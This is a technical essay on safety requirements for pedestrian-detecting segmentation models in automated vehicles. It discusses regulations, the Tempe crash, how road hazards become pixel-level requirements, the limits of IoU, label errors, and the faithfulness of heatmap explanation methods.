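UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, includes a prescriptive test. A pedestrian crosses in front of the car at no more than 5 km/h, in plain view, on a path that would lead to an impact within 0.2 metres of the car's centre line. The car must avoid the collision at every speed up to the system's maximum. Two laboratories running the test should reach the same verdict, and a manufacturer knows in advance what the car must do. US law also favours such tests, since federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective.

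The pedestrian in this track test isn't pushing a bicycle, so a system that passes perfectly may still fail on a person who is, and the assessor has no ground for refusing it a pass. The committee that wrote the test decides which situations matter, perhaps years before anyone trains the model. Fixed tests also suit learned systems badly, because a developer can collect training data that resembles the test.

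A safety case can cover the bicycle and anything else in the ODD. But the assessor has to decide almost everything that a fixed test settles beforehand: whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the test images resemble the streets, whether an explanation of a failure is faithful, and how much risk is "unreasonable". The manufacturer writes the argument, chooses most of the evidence and knows the system far better than any authority does. Nimrod is an example of how a safety case can fail when everyone involved expects it to conclude that the system is safe.

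Differences between assessors matter more under the UN rules because type approvals carry over between participating countries, so a country that receives a vehicle relies on someone else's assessment of its safety case. Switzerland raised the issue of approval authorities' competence in January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative replied that the draft's requirements applied only to authorities that grant approvals. The guidance document should narrow the differences between assessors, but it can't ensure that they agree on whether an argument is convincing.

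Combining fixed tests with a safety case, as the Chinese and EU rules do, looks better than using either alone. The tests set a minimum that a manufacturer can't argue its way around, and the safety case covers what they leave out. Explanations belong almost entirely in the safety case, because a car that stops passes a track test regardless of which parts of the image its network used.

| Document | Evidence demanded | Role given to explanation |
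| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis, safety goals, tests, safety case | No requirement |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiencies, triggering conditions, acceptance criteria, validation | No requirement; useful for finding triggering conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety requirements, dataset evidence, assurance argument | One property among several; the developer argues which matter |
| UL 4600 | Full safety case, independent assessment, performance indicators | No general requirement; possible evidence |
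| AMLAS | Documents and argument fragments for six stages | Mentioned; must link to safety if made a requirement |
| ISO/PAS 34506 | Qualification of the simulator and its use | Outside its subject |
| UN R185 and GTR 26 | Audited management system, safety case, three kinds of testing, monitoring | No reported duty; debate on end-to-end systems under way |
| EU type approval | Tests, documentation, safety management system | AI Act transparency rule doesn't apply directly |
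| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation against safety principles; details pending | No rule |
| US federal practice | Self-certification, crash reports | No rule |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Safety case and conformity tests | No reported duty |
| International AI safety project | Proposed failure-rate target, divided among subsystems | Poor interpretability named as a problem; no agreed text |

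## Turning a road hazard into a requirement on pixels

The duty not to hit a pedestrian applies to the whole vehicle, so nobody can check a label map against it directly. ISO 21448 and the newer laws leave the developer to convert this duty into distances, pixels and numbers of video frames. Each conversion depends on an assumption that an assessor can question.

### A fatal crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across its lane at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the driving system's records. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.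 Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking towards the car's lane.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision, travelling at 72 km/h. It could have stopped in roughly 42 metres without exceeding the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. The system did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. The human operator had been looking down, towards her phone, until about a second before the crash.

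The recorded classes came from radar and lidar, not from a segmentation model. But the crash is a warning for anyone writing a requirement on pixels, because the car hit the woman even though its sensors had detected her in time.

### From braking distance to pixel height

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the camera component of SMIRK, a research emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). SMIRK must therefore brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To support this, the camera component must identify pedestrians when the radar estimates that they are less than four seconds from collision. At its top speed of 70 km/h, SMIRK travels 78 metres in four seconds, which is consistent with the 80-metre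 range in most of the component's numerical requirements.

Another way to set the distance is to calculate how far the car needs to stop. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, use

$$d = d_s + d_v + \left\lceil \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} \right\rceil + \lceil v\,t \rceil$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $t$ the processing time, here 0.4 seconds. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole metre. The other terms are a margin of 2 metres and the 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front. At 30 km/h with a friction of 0.3, the distance is 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 metres.

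At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres with a friction of 0.3, which describes a slippery road. With 0.8, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, it gives 25 metres. An assessor should check this assumption first, since it changes the distance at which the model has to work by a factor of almost two.

Feifel and colleagues calculate that an adult 1.7 metres tall, 22 metres away, is about 190 pixels tall in a Cityscapes image. Pixel height is inversely proportional to distance, so at 45 metres the same adult is about 93 pixels tall. A child one metre tall is only about 55 pixels tall at that distance, so the requirement has to be based on the child's height.

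The same arithmetic shows which details are too small to require a model to segment. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) estimates that one pixel covers about 0.9 centimetres at 50 metres for a camera whose 1,080 rows span ten metres at that distance. For the Cityscapes camera, a pixel covers nearer 2 centimetres, so a bicycle tyre 50 metres away is a pixel or two wide. It is therefore reasonable to require the model to find the cyclist, but not to trace the wheel.

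### How many misses, and how many in a row

SMIRK's camera component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. SMIRK's developers checked in simulation that the figure was workable, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does start from the safety target, using an aircraft that must notice "No Entry" signs while taxiing. The system may fail to report a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 occasions. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, so it fails when it misses 7 or more. If each image is missed independently with probability $p$, then

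$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This stays within the target up to a $p$ of about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1. At that limit, the model misses one image in ten, but the formula gives a system that misses only about 5 signs in 100,000.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Suppose a model misses people whose legs overlap a wheel, and the overlap lasts for all 12 images. If these people are a tenth of all pedestrians and the model detects everyone else in every image, its miss rate per image is still 0.1, but it fails on one pedestrian in ten, which is 500 times the target. A requirement on road users therefore needs to limit how many people the model misses in all 12 images, as well as the miss rate per image.

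The car also keeps moving during confirmation. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, it travels almost 17 metres over 12 images. To confirm an answer by 45 metres, the system has to start at about 62 metres, where the adult is only 68 pixels tall and the child 40.

SMIRK also requires that in at least 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. If misses were independent, only about 96% of runs would pass at a 7% miss rate, and reaching 99% would require a miss rate of about 3.3%.

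How long a detector can miss an object without causing a crash depends on the rest of the system. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated this limit for a lidar detector and a stopped car ahead. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking was 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames at 10 frames a second. Their tracker, which follows objects over time, drops an object only after 9 consecutive missed frames, so the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash.

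The 9-frame margin exists only if the tracker keeps its history. A developer could not count on it in a system like the one in Tempe, which discarded an object's history when its class changed. The figures also apply only to approaching a stationary car at up to 40 km/h, and a walking pedestrian would require a new calculation.

### Which confusions are acceptable

The Cityscapes labelling rules class a human as a person if they would walk to move one metre, and as a rider if they would use a device such as a bicycle. If a model confuses these two classes, the car may still brake in the same way. But if the model labels a person as road, the segmentation map shows free space where someone is standing.

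A requirement can list the confusions and what each one depends on. For the person with the bicycle, it might look like this:

| True class | Model's label | Likely effect | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Rider | Still an obstacle, but the predicted movement may be too fast | Tolerable if the car yields to both and keeps the track |
| Person | Bicycle | Still an obstacle, but the predicted path may follow the lane | Tolerable on the same conditions |
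| Person | Pole | An obstacle that is not expected to move | Counts as a miss |
| Person | Road | Free space | Counts as a miss |
| Road | Person | Ghost braking | Has its own limit |

*IDD-AW* (2023), a benchmark for unstructured traffic and bad weather, applies a similar idea in its Safe mIoU score. The score penalises errors on safety-critical classes according to how far apart the true and predicted classes are in a tree of categories. This is better than treating all errors alike, but distance in the tree reflects how similar two classes are, which may not match how differently the car reacts to them. In the Tempe crash, classifying a person with a bicycle as a "bicycle" contributed to a death, even though the two categories seem close.

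### Why mean IoU is not enough

A Cityscapes image measures 2048 × 1024, or 2,097,152 pixels. An adult pedestrian about 70 metres away is about 20 pixels wide and 60 tall, which is 1,200 pixels if we treat the outline as a rectangle. If a segmentation model misses the pedestrian completely, it mislabels about 0.06% of the image.

Suppose the person class covers 60,000 pixels in total, and the model misses the pedestrian's 1,200 pixels but labels all the others correctly. Its IoU for the class is 58,800/60,000, or 0.98. This lowers the mean IoU over 19 classes by about a tenth of a percentage point. If every image in a test set had the same pixel counts, a model could miss one such pedestrian in each image and still score 0.98 for the class.

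The score can also rank models in the wrong order. If the 60,000 pixels are fifty pedestrians of 20 × 60 pixels each, a model that misses one pedestrian entirely scores 0.98. A model that finds all fifty but draws each outline one pixel too tight on each side covers 18 × 58 pixels per person and scores 0.87.

Object-level recall, the share of people that the model finds, ranks these two models correctly. It also falls far more than IoU when the model misses a person who covers few pixels. If the 60,000 pixels belong to one nearby person and one distant one, missing the distant person still leaves the IoU at 0.98, but recall falls to 50%. Computing recall requires a rule for when a person counts as found and ground truth that separates individuals, which Cordts and colleagues provided for people and vehicles in Cityscapes.

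It also matters which people the test counts. The usual test of pedestrian detectors on Cityscapes images counts only those at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues point out that this can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car. It could also leave out a person half hidden by the bicycle they are pushing. Feifel and colleagues instead use the segmentation labels to separate clearly visible people from those hidden by objects or crowds. They then divide the visible people by height at 190 pixels, which corresponds to the 22-metre braking distance they use.

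### Counting missed people by braking zone

Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, apply this kind of counting to a segmentation model. They first had to address the fact that a label map doesn't separate individuals, so two people standing together form one patch of "person" pixels. If that patch perfectly covers two equally large people, comparing it with either person alone gives an IoU of only 0.5.

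Their measure, the fair component-wise IoU (fIoU), leaves out the part of the prediction that correctly covers someone else. For a person with pixels $T$, a predicted patch $P$ and other people's pixels $O$,

$$\text{fIoU} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|(T \cup P) \setminus (P \cap O)|}$$

In the two-person example, each person now scores 1. A person counts as found when their fIoU exceeds a threshold the evaluator chooses.

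Brüggemann and colleagues then use depth data to place each person in one of three nested zones ahead of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. The zones are 12.5 metres long (emergency braking), 25 metres (normal braking) and 50 metres (twice the normal braking distance). They sort the misses by zone, without numerical weights, and treat those outside all three as irrelevant for the moment, unless the model keeps missing the same person in later images.

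They tested a DeepLabV3+ model that scores 83.5% mean IoU on Cityscapes, using 50 computer-generated street images with 893 pedestrians.

| Zone | People | Missed completely | fIoU of 50% or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 893 | 244 (27%) | 659 (74%) |
| Up to 50 m | 305 | 15 (4.9%) | 125 (41%) |
| Up to 25 m | 95 | 1 (1.1%) | 12 (13%) |
| Up to 12.5 m | 32 | 1 (3.1%) | 3 (9%) |

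The model missed more than a quarter of all pedestrians, but most of those were far away or off to the side. The only person it missed within 25 metres was also within 12.5 metres, too close for emergency braking to prevent a collision. In the 50-metre zone, the model failed on either one person in twenty or two in five, depending on the threshold for how much of a person it has to cover.

These numbers are more informative about the method than about the model. The test used only fifty images, and their artificial look may explain some of the misses, because the model had been trained on real photographs. Brüggemann and colleagues call their zones placeholders and left out the paths of both the car and the pedestrian. The zone lengths also don't seem to include processing time.

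They give the nearest zone the highest priority, which is also debatable. A requirement meant to prevent collisions should focus mainly on areas further out, where the car can still stop comfortably. Between 25 and 50 metres, the model completely missed 14 of 210 people, or 6.7%.

### Measures that weigh pixels by their position

Some researchers still evaluate segmentation pixel by pixel but don't count every pixel equally. *What Does Really Count* (2023) proposes an IoU that weights each pixel by its relevance to the driving task. Cheng, Knoll and Liao filter out harmless errors. Their method first discards errors outside a critical region of the image, then errors on an object's edge where the model chose the class on the other side of that edge. Finally, it slides a small square window over the image and reports "unsafe" if the share of wrong pixels inside reaches a limit. For example,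 if the limit is 20%, 8 wrong pixels in a 5 × 5 window (32%) produce an "unsafe" result.

This would fail the model that missed a whole pedestrian and pass the one that drew every outline a pixel too tight, even though the first model has the higher IoU. It works only if the planner keeps enough distance from objects to allow for the edge errors. The window size also needs care, because an image can pass with a small window and fail with a larger one.

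The risk an object poses depends on more than its position. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for perception, criticises common detection scores for ignoring the type and speed of objects. A pedestrian 40 metres away who is walking into the lane matters more than one at 20 metres who is walking away from it.

### Errors in the ground truth

All of these measures treat the ground truth as correct. The two Cityscapes labellers disagreed on 4% of pixels, or about 84,000 per image, enough to cover seventy of the distant pedestrians. Much of that may be harmless disagreement about edges, but edge pixels make up a large part of a small object. If a labeller draws the 20 × 60 pedestrian two pixels too tight all round, a perfect model scores an IoU of only 0.75 on that person. A threshold above 0.75 for people of this size would therefore partly measure the labeller's accuracy.

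Some labels differ from reality by design. According to Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, foreground objects never have holes, so anything visible through an object gets that object's class. If this rule is applied literally, a shin seen through a bicycle's frame is labelled "bicycle" in the ground truth, and a model that correctly labels it as person loses points. Where labellers couldn't see the boundary between people, they labelled the whole group together, so the individuals can't be counted from the labels.

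Scoring ignores void areas, which include caravans, trailers, guard rails, and other static or moving things grouped under catch-all labels. Annotators would most likely give one of these catch-all labels to a load that has fallen off a lorry. A model that labels the load as road would then get the same score as one that marks it as an obstacle, so an assessor needs a different test set to check how a model handles fallen loads.

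The labels also contain plain mistakes, and researchers have built tools to find them. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) trains a DeepLabV3+ model and then, in images held out of training, looks for pixels whose given label the model assigns a low probability. In the finely labelled Cityscapes images, this method found areas of road, sky, car and sidewalk that the labellers had left unlabelled. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) also found objects in Cityscapes that labellers had overlooked or given the wrong class.

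*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) removes some labels, changes the class of others and adds false ones, then trains a model to detect these errors. The method outperformed earlier ones, including on real errors in Cityscapes.

Finding examples doesn't show how common such errors are, because the tools pick out the most suspicious places first. People have to recheck a random sample of images to estimate the rate. The tools can also miss the same things as the model under test. If both miss a dark figure beside a parked van, neither will reveal that the label is missing.

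Even a few missing labels can make a model appear to meet a safety limit that it fails. Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians appear in a test set and the labellers overlooked 20 of them, mostly people who are hard to see. The model misses 60 of the 980 labelled pedestrians and 15 of the 20 unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 6.1%, which meets SMIRK's limit of 7%, but its true miss rate is 7.5%. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* deals with this by requiring correct labels for every pedestrian in the data. A simulator can meet this requirement because it generates the labels along with the images. With real photographs, the developer has to estimate how many people the labellers missed and leave a margin for them.

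## Asking which parts of the image produced a label

A developer who counts missed pedestrians learns how often a model fails, but not why. If the model labels the shins of the person pushing the bicycle as rider, the cause could be the wheel beside them, the hands on the handlebars or something about the trousers, and fixing each would require different new training images. Developers usually try to tell such causes apart with a heatmap (also called an attribution or saliency map), which scores how much each input pixel contributed to an output. Heatmaps are easy to produce, but checking whether one is faithful to the model is much harder.

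### Choosing a target region

Researchers developed most heatmap methods for classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A classifier has a single score for "bicycle", so a method can work out which pixels raised it. A segmentation model scores every class at every pixel, which with 19 classes comes to about 40 million scores for one Cityscapes image. A method can produce a heatmap for one pixel's score, but Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a person would then have to study thousands of maps to understand one class in one image.

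The developer therefore chooses a target region, the set of output pixels whose labels the explanation should account for, and adds up the scores of one class inside it:

$$s_c = \sum_{(i,j)\in M} y^c_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the target region and $y^c_{ij}$ is the logit of class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$. Since $s_c$ is a single number, methods designed for classifiers work on it.

The heatmap's meaning depends on $M$ and $c$. If $M$ is the shin pixels, the heatmap concerns the evidence for the wrong label when $c$ is rider and for the right label when $c$ is person. If $M$ covers every pixel labelled rider in the image, the heatmap mixes the walker with all the real cyclists in the street and does little to explain the error.

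A good target region doesn't guarantee an informative heatmap. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, observe that heatmaps for segmentation models typically resemble the predicted mask. That can be perfectly faithful, because most of the evidence for a bicycle is usually on the bicycle. But the label map already showed where the bicycle was. A heatmap that covers the whole person looks reassuring, and it would look much the same whether the model relied on the outline, the legs or the fabric of a coat. (Dreyer and colleagues instead make separate heatmaps for concepts, which are human-nameable features such as a wheel.)

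### Heatmaps from gradients

The gradient of $s_c$ with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One run of the model and one backward pass give the gradient for every pixel. The raw map is usually noisy, so SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the image with added noise, and integrated gradients averages it over copies at different intensities. *Neuroscope* (Schorr, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2021), which describes a toolbox for explaining traffic-scene models, warns that a feature can contribute a lot overall even if changing it slightly has little effect.

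Other methods work on the feature maps inside the network. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted a popular classifier method, Grad-CAM, and named the result Seg-Grad-CAM. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer, computes the gradient of $s_c$ with respect to each of their $N$ cells, and averages these gradients into one weight per map:

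$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. Software then enlarges $L$ to the size of the image.

The user has to choose which layer the heatmap is computed from. Vinogradova and colleagues found that heatmaps from early layers resembled edge drawings, while those from layers closer to the output increasingly resembled the predicted mask. They preferred the bottleneck, the coarsest layer in the middle of the network. In AD-SAM, one cell of the merged grid covers 16 × 16 input pixels. A pedestrian of 20 × 60 pixels has an area of less than five cells, so a heatmap at that resolution could not separate the shin from the wheel.

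The averaging step also discards location. Suppose a feature map responds to wheels and has the value 2 both at the pushed bicycle and at a bicycle parked across the street. The gradient of the rider score for the shins is 0.8 at the pushed bicycle and 0 at the parked one, because the parked one doesn't affect that score. The average over these two cells is 0.4, so Seg-Grad-CAM highlights both bicycles equally, with a value of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmaps can extend beyond the area that could have influenced the chosen pixel.

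This weakens the example of the network that recognised the sky by nearby trees. That example comes from the same 2020 paper and rests on one Seg-Grad-CAM heatmap, where the strongest highlight was on a tree. Vinogradova and colleagues wrote only that tree pixels "may be highly informative" for the sky. They don't report covering the tree to see if the sky label changed.

Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, fix the location problem by multiplying each cell by its own gradient:

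$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{Up}\Big[\text{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big]\odot A^k\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. Pool summarises the gradients within small windows, and Up enlarges the result to the original size. With a window of one cell, the pushed bicycle gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the parked one gets 0. With a window as large as the whole map, the method is the same as Seg-Grad-CAM. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes a similar change and includes Cityscapes among its test datasets.

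Hasany and colleagues supported their method mainly by visually comparing results on a few images. They also reran the model on only the highlighted part of an image, but that part was often too small for the model to reproduce its prediction. The prediction failed completely for one image of a bird when gradients were averaged within each window. Taking the maximum in each window instead kept more of the image and worked better.

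### Covering parts of the image

Anyone who can run a model can also cover part of the image and see what happens. Occlusion slides a patch, often grey, across the image and records how far the score of the target region falls at each position:

$$h(P) = s_c(x) - s_c(x \text{ with patch } P \text{ covered})$$

Covering a Cityscapes image one 32 × 32 pixel patch at a time, without overlap, takes 2,048 runs of the model. At AD-SAM's speed of 5 images a second, one heatmap takes nearly seven minutes. Gipiškis and colleagues describe work in which the patch's size and colour affected the result, and covering patches changed segmentation scores less than it changes classifiers' scores. One likely reason is that most of a large object stays visible around a small patch.

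Single patches can miss evidence that the model has in duplicate. If either wheel is enough to make the model label the shins as rider, covering one at a time changes nothing. RISE, a randomised method, hides many places at once. It generates random masks $B_n$, runs the model on each masked image and adds the masks together, weighted by how well the label survived:

$$H \propto \sum_{n} w_n B_n$$

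For segmentation, Hasany and colleagues set $w_n$ to the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the old and new predictions divided by the sum of their sizes. They used 2,000 masks per heatmap and warn that too few masks tend to produce spurious patterns. *Explainability of Image Semantic Segmentation Through SHAP Values* adapts another classifier method, SHAP, which estimates the average contribution of each part of an image over many combinations of the other parts.

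### The smallest image that keeps the label

Grid saliency replaces trial and error with a search for the smallest part of the image that preserves the label in the target region. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed it at Bosch's AI research centre. A map $S$ has values from 0 (cover this pixel) to 1 (keep it), and the covered parts take on a neutral image $a$, such as a constant colour:

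$$p(x,S) = x\odot S + a\odot(1-S)$$

The method then looks for

$$S^* = \arg\min_S\; \lambda\lVert S\rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert M\odot\max\big(f_c(x)-f_c(p(x,S)),\,0\big)\rVert_1}{\lVert M\rVert_1}$$

where $f_c$ is the model's output for class $c$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. The first term is a charge for every bit of image kept. The second is the average confidence lost in the target region, so if covering the street lowers the rider score of every shin pixel from 0.9 to 0.6, the penalty is 0.3. A gain in confidence costs nothing. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller retained area.

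For an object that fills its own mask, this search would often return most of the object. Hoyer and colleagues therefore also made a context version, which always keeps the target region visible and searches only for the surroundings that the label needs. It starts from $p(x,M)$, the object on a plain background, and restores parts of the street:

$$p_{\text{context}}(x,M,S) = x\odot S + p(x,M)\odot(1-S)$$

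This avoids the redrawn mask. The resulting map can also be empty, which means the model reaches its original confidence from the object alone. Hoyer and colleagues got empty maps for some large, clearly visible groups of pedestrians.

Hoyer and colleagues report that the area retained by the search generally included more than the important pixels, and that they could often shrink it without much harm to the label. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) describes a later method that starts from the predicted object, expands it until the area is sufficient to preserve the prediction, and only then optimises. This method can also show whether the prediction depends on the whole object.

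### A bias planted in handwritten digits

Researchers normally don't know what a correct heatmap would look like, so Hoyer and colleagues made images for which they did. Each was a greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels, showing a handwritten digit on a background with one texture in its upper half and another in its lower half. A network had to segment the digit and name it. In the biased versions, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one of the two halves. That texture appeared only with that digit when the bias was strong, but also with other digits when it was weak.

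They combined ten digits with five textures and generated each dataset from five random seeds. Each training set had 50,000 images and each test set 1,000. They first tested the trained networks on images without the bias. IoU fell clearly for the biased digit, and further under the strong bias, so the networks had learned to use the background.

The researchers then applied context grid saliency and three gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) to the biased images. To measure detection, they averaged the heatmap over the background, which should give a high value for the biased digit and a low one for the other digits. To measure localisation, they calculated the share of the heatmap's background weight that fell in the half with the planted texture, which would be 0.5 by chance.

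| Method | Detecting the bias | Locating it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid saliency | Clear difference between biased and unbiased digits | Above 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients | High for the biased digit, but also for unbiased ones | Near 0.5 |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Unreliable; depends on the texture | Near 0.5 |

Grid saliency gave similar results with three different encoders. Under the weak bias, it also roughly tracked how much each digit's IoU had dropped. These results are good evidence that the method can find a background cue that a network relies on.

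The heatmap had only 4 × 4 cells and had to highlight the correct half of the image, which is much easier than finding a handlebar in a street. The comparison also left out other perturbation methods and Seg-Grad-CAM, which appeared at about the same time.

Grid saliency missed one effect. When the nine was the biased digit, the networks also performed worse on fours, most likely because they treated the texture as evidence for a nine. The heatmaps for fours didn't reveal this, since the method identifies only context that supports a label. In a street scene, it could show that a bicycle supported the label "rider", but not that a bus shelter had lowered the score for "person".

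### What Cityscapes models take from the surroundings

Hoyer and colleagues then analysed a DeepLabV3+ model with a small encoder on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. The heatmap had 16 × 32 cells, each covering 64 × 64 pixels, and each search took 80 steps. Because the cells were coarse, the main analysis used only objects of at least 10,000 pixels. If a pedestrian is three times as tall as wide, this threshold excludes adults more than about 24 metres away.

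For each class, they added up the retained context by ground truth label. They compared the result with a band of pixels around each object, because riders always have some road near them. For riders, the retained context shifted from road, vegetation and buildings towards bicycles. For cars, it shifted towards road, sidewalk and other cars. The rider figures come from 39 images and the person figures from 45.

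They also examined errors, accepting regions as small as 625 pixels. These rows concern people:

| Ground truth | Model's label | Images | Context on bicycle | Context on building | Context on other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% | 2% |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3% | 22% | 5% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% | 15% |

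The last two rows are the study's closest match to the case of the person pushing a bicycle. Bicycle made up 3% of the retained context when the model correctly labelled a walker as person, and six times that share when it mislabelled a walker as rider.

Nearby bicycles may well cause the model to mislabel walkers as riders, but the error figures don't establish this. Mislabelled walkers probably have a bicycle next to them more often than other walkers do, so any method that keeps some of the surroundings would keep more bicycle pixels for them. A comparison with the band of neighbouring pixels could have corrected for this, but the error figures don't include one.

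The figures also can't show how often the model depends on context. Hoyer and colleagues left out every image with an empty context map, which is the result when the model needs no context. They also left out searches that failed to restore the original confidence closely enough. An assessor would need those cases counted to know what share of pedestrians the model recognises without help from their surroundings.

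In one image, the model split a cyclist in two, correctly labelling the legs as rider but wrongly labelling the upper body as person. Hoyer and colleagues treated each part as a separate target region and explained its label. The retained context included the bicycle for the legs but not for the upper body. This is consistent with the model labelling a human shape as rider when a bicycle is close by and as person otherwise. Such a rule would also mislabel the legs of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

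The opposite error occurred with a pedestrian pushing a stroller. The model labelled the arms, head and shoulders as rider and the rest of the body as person. For the mislabelled part, the heatmap marked the arms and the stroller's handles. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the arm pose caused the error, possibly along with the handles, which resemble handlebars. Someone pushing a bicycle holds their arms similarly, so a developer should look for more images of people pushing strollers and bicycles.

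These remain hypotheses until someone tests them by changing the image. Hoyer and colleagues ran such a test on an image from the general dataset COCO, in which a model had labelled a cow on a road as a horse. When they removed the surroundings, the model labelled it as a cow. The equivalent test here would be to remove the bicycle and leave the walker.

### Which method to use

The choice of method depends mostly on access to the model and on how local the question is. An assessor who receives a finished component from a supplier may be able to run it but not read its gradients, leaving occlusion and randomised masking as the options.

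| Method | Work per heatmap | Finest detail | Access needed | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | One pixel, but noisy | Gradients | A quick look |
| Seg-Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | One feature-map cell | Gradients and an inner layer | A class across the whole image |
| Seg-XRes-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | One feature-map cell | Gradients and an inner layer | One person or part of one |
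| Occlusion | One run per patch, often thousands | One patch | Outputs only | A supplier's closed model |
| Randomised masking | About 2,000 runs | Coarse | Outputs only | Evidence that exists in duplicate |
| Grid saliency | 80 forward and backward passes on Cityscapes | 64 × 64 pixels on Cityscapes | Gradients | Reliance on surroundings |

It makes sense to run Seg-XRes-CAM on all the mislabelled shins first, since it takes little compute, and then run context grid saliency on those where the heatmap highlights areas away from the person. None of these methods needs to run in the car, so even several minutes per image is acceptable for a few hundred failures.

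### Does the heatmap depend on the model at all?

A heatmap can't explain a trained network if it would look the same for an untrained one. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to test this for classifiers. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. If it hardly changes, it depends on the image (often its edges) and not on anything the model learned. In a companion test, the tester trains a model on shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with those of the model trained on the correct labels.

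Gipiškis and colleagues note that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass some of these checks. Guided back-propagation, which sharpens gradient maps by dropping negative values during the backward pass, does worse. Schorr and colleagues describe its maps as easier to interpret but not completely faithful to the model. These results come from classifiers, and Schorr and colleagues assume that the favourable results for gradients carry over to segmentation because the calculation is so similar.

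Passing the weight randomisation test means less for segmentation. Randomising the weights ruins the predicted mask, so a heatmap that only copies the mask will also change, and will pass the test without explaining anything. An assessor can use the test to reject a method, but needs other evidence to accept one.

### The March 2026 benchmark

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, test heatmaps by covering the pixels that each one ranks highest. They start from the average probability of class $c$ in the target region, $s(M)$. They cover the top 20% of pixels inside the region with a mean value and record the relative fall, which they call the target deletion drop (TDD). Doing the same with the top 20% outside the region gives the off-target deletion drop (ODD). Leakage is the ratio of their sizes:

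$$\text{TDD} = \frac{s(M)-s_{\text{in}}(M)}{s(M)}, \quad \text{ODD} = \frac{s(M)-s_{\text{out}}(M)}{s(M)}, \quad \text{leakage} = \frac{|\text{ODD}|}{|\text{TDD}|}$$

The original formulas add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Suppose the model's average confidence for the walker's pixels is 0.90. Covering the top target pixels lowers it by 0.45, to 0.45, so the TDD is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. Covering the top off-target pixels lowers it by 0.09, to 0.81, so the ODD is 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. Leakage is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

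Stability is the average correlation between the heatmap of an image and the heatmaps of copies altered slightly by noise, blur, a horizontal flip, or a change in brightness or contrast. The benchmark also records running time and insertion gain, which is the confidence that returns when the tester puts the top target pixels back into a blank image.

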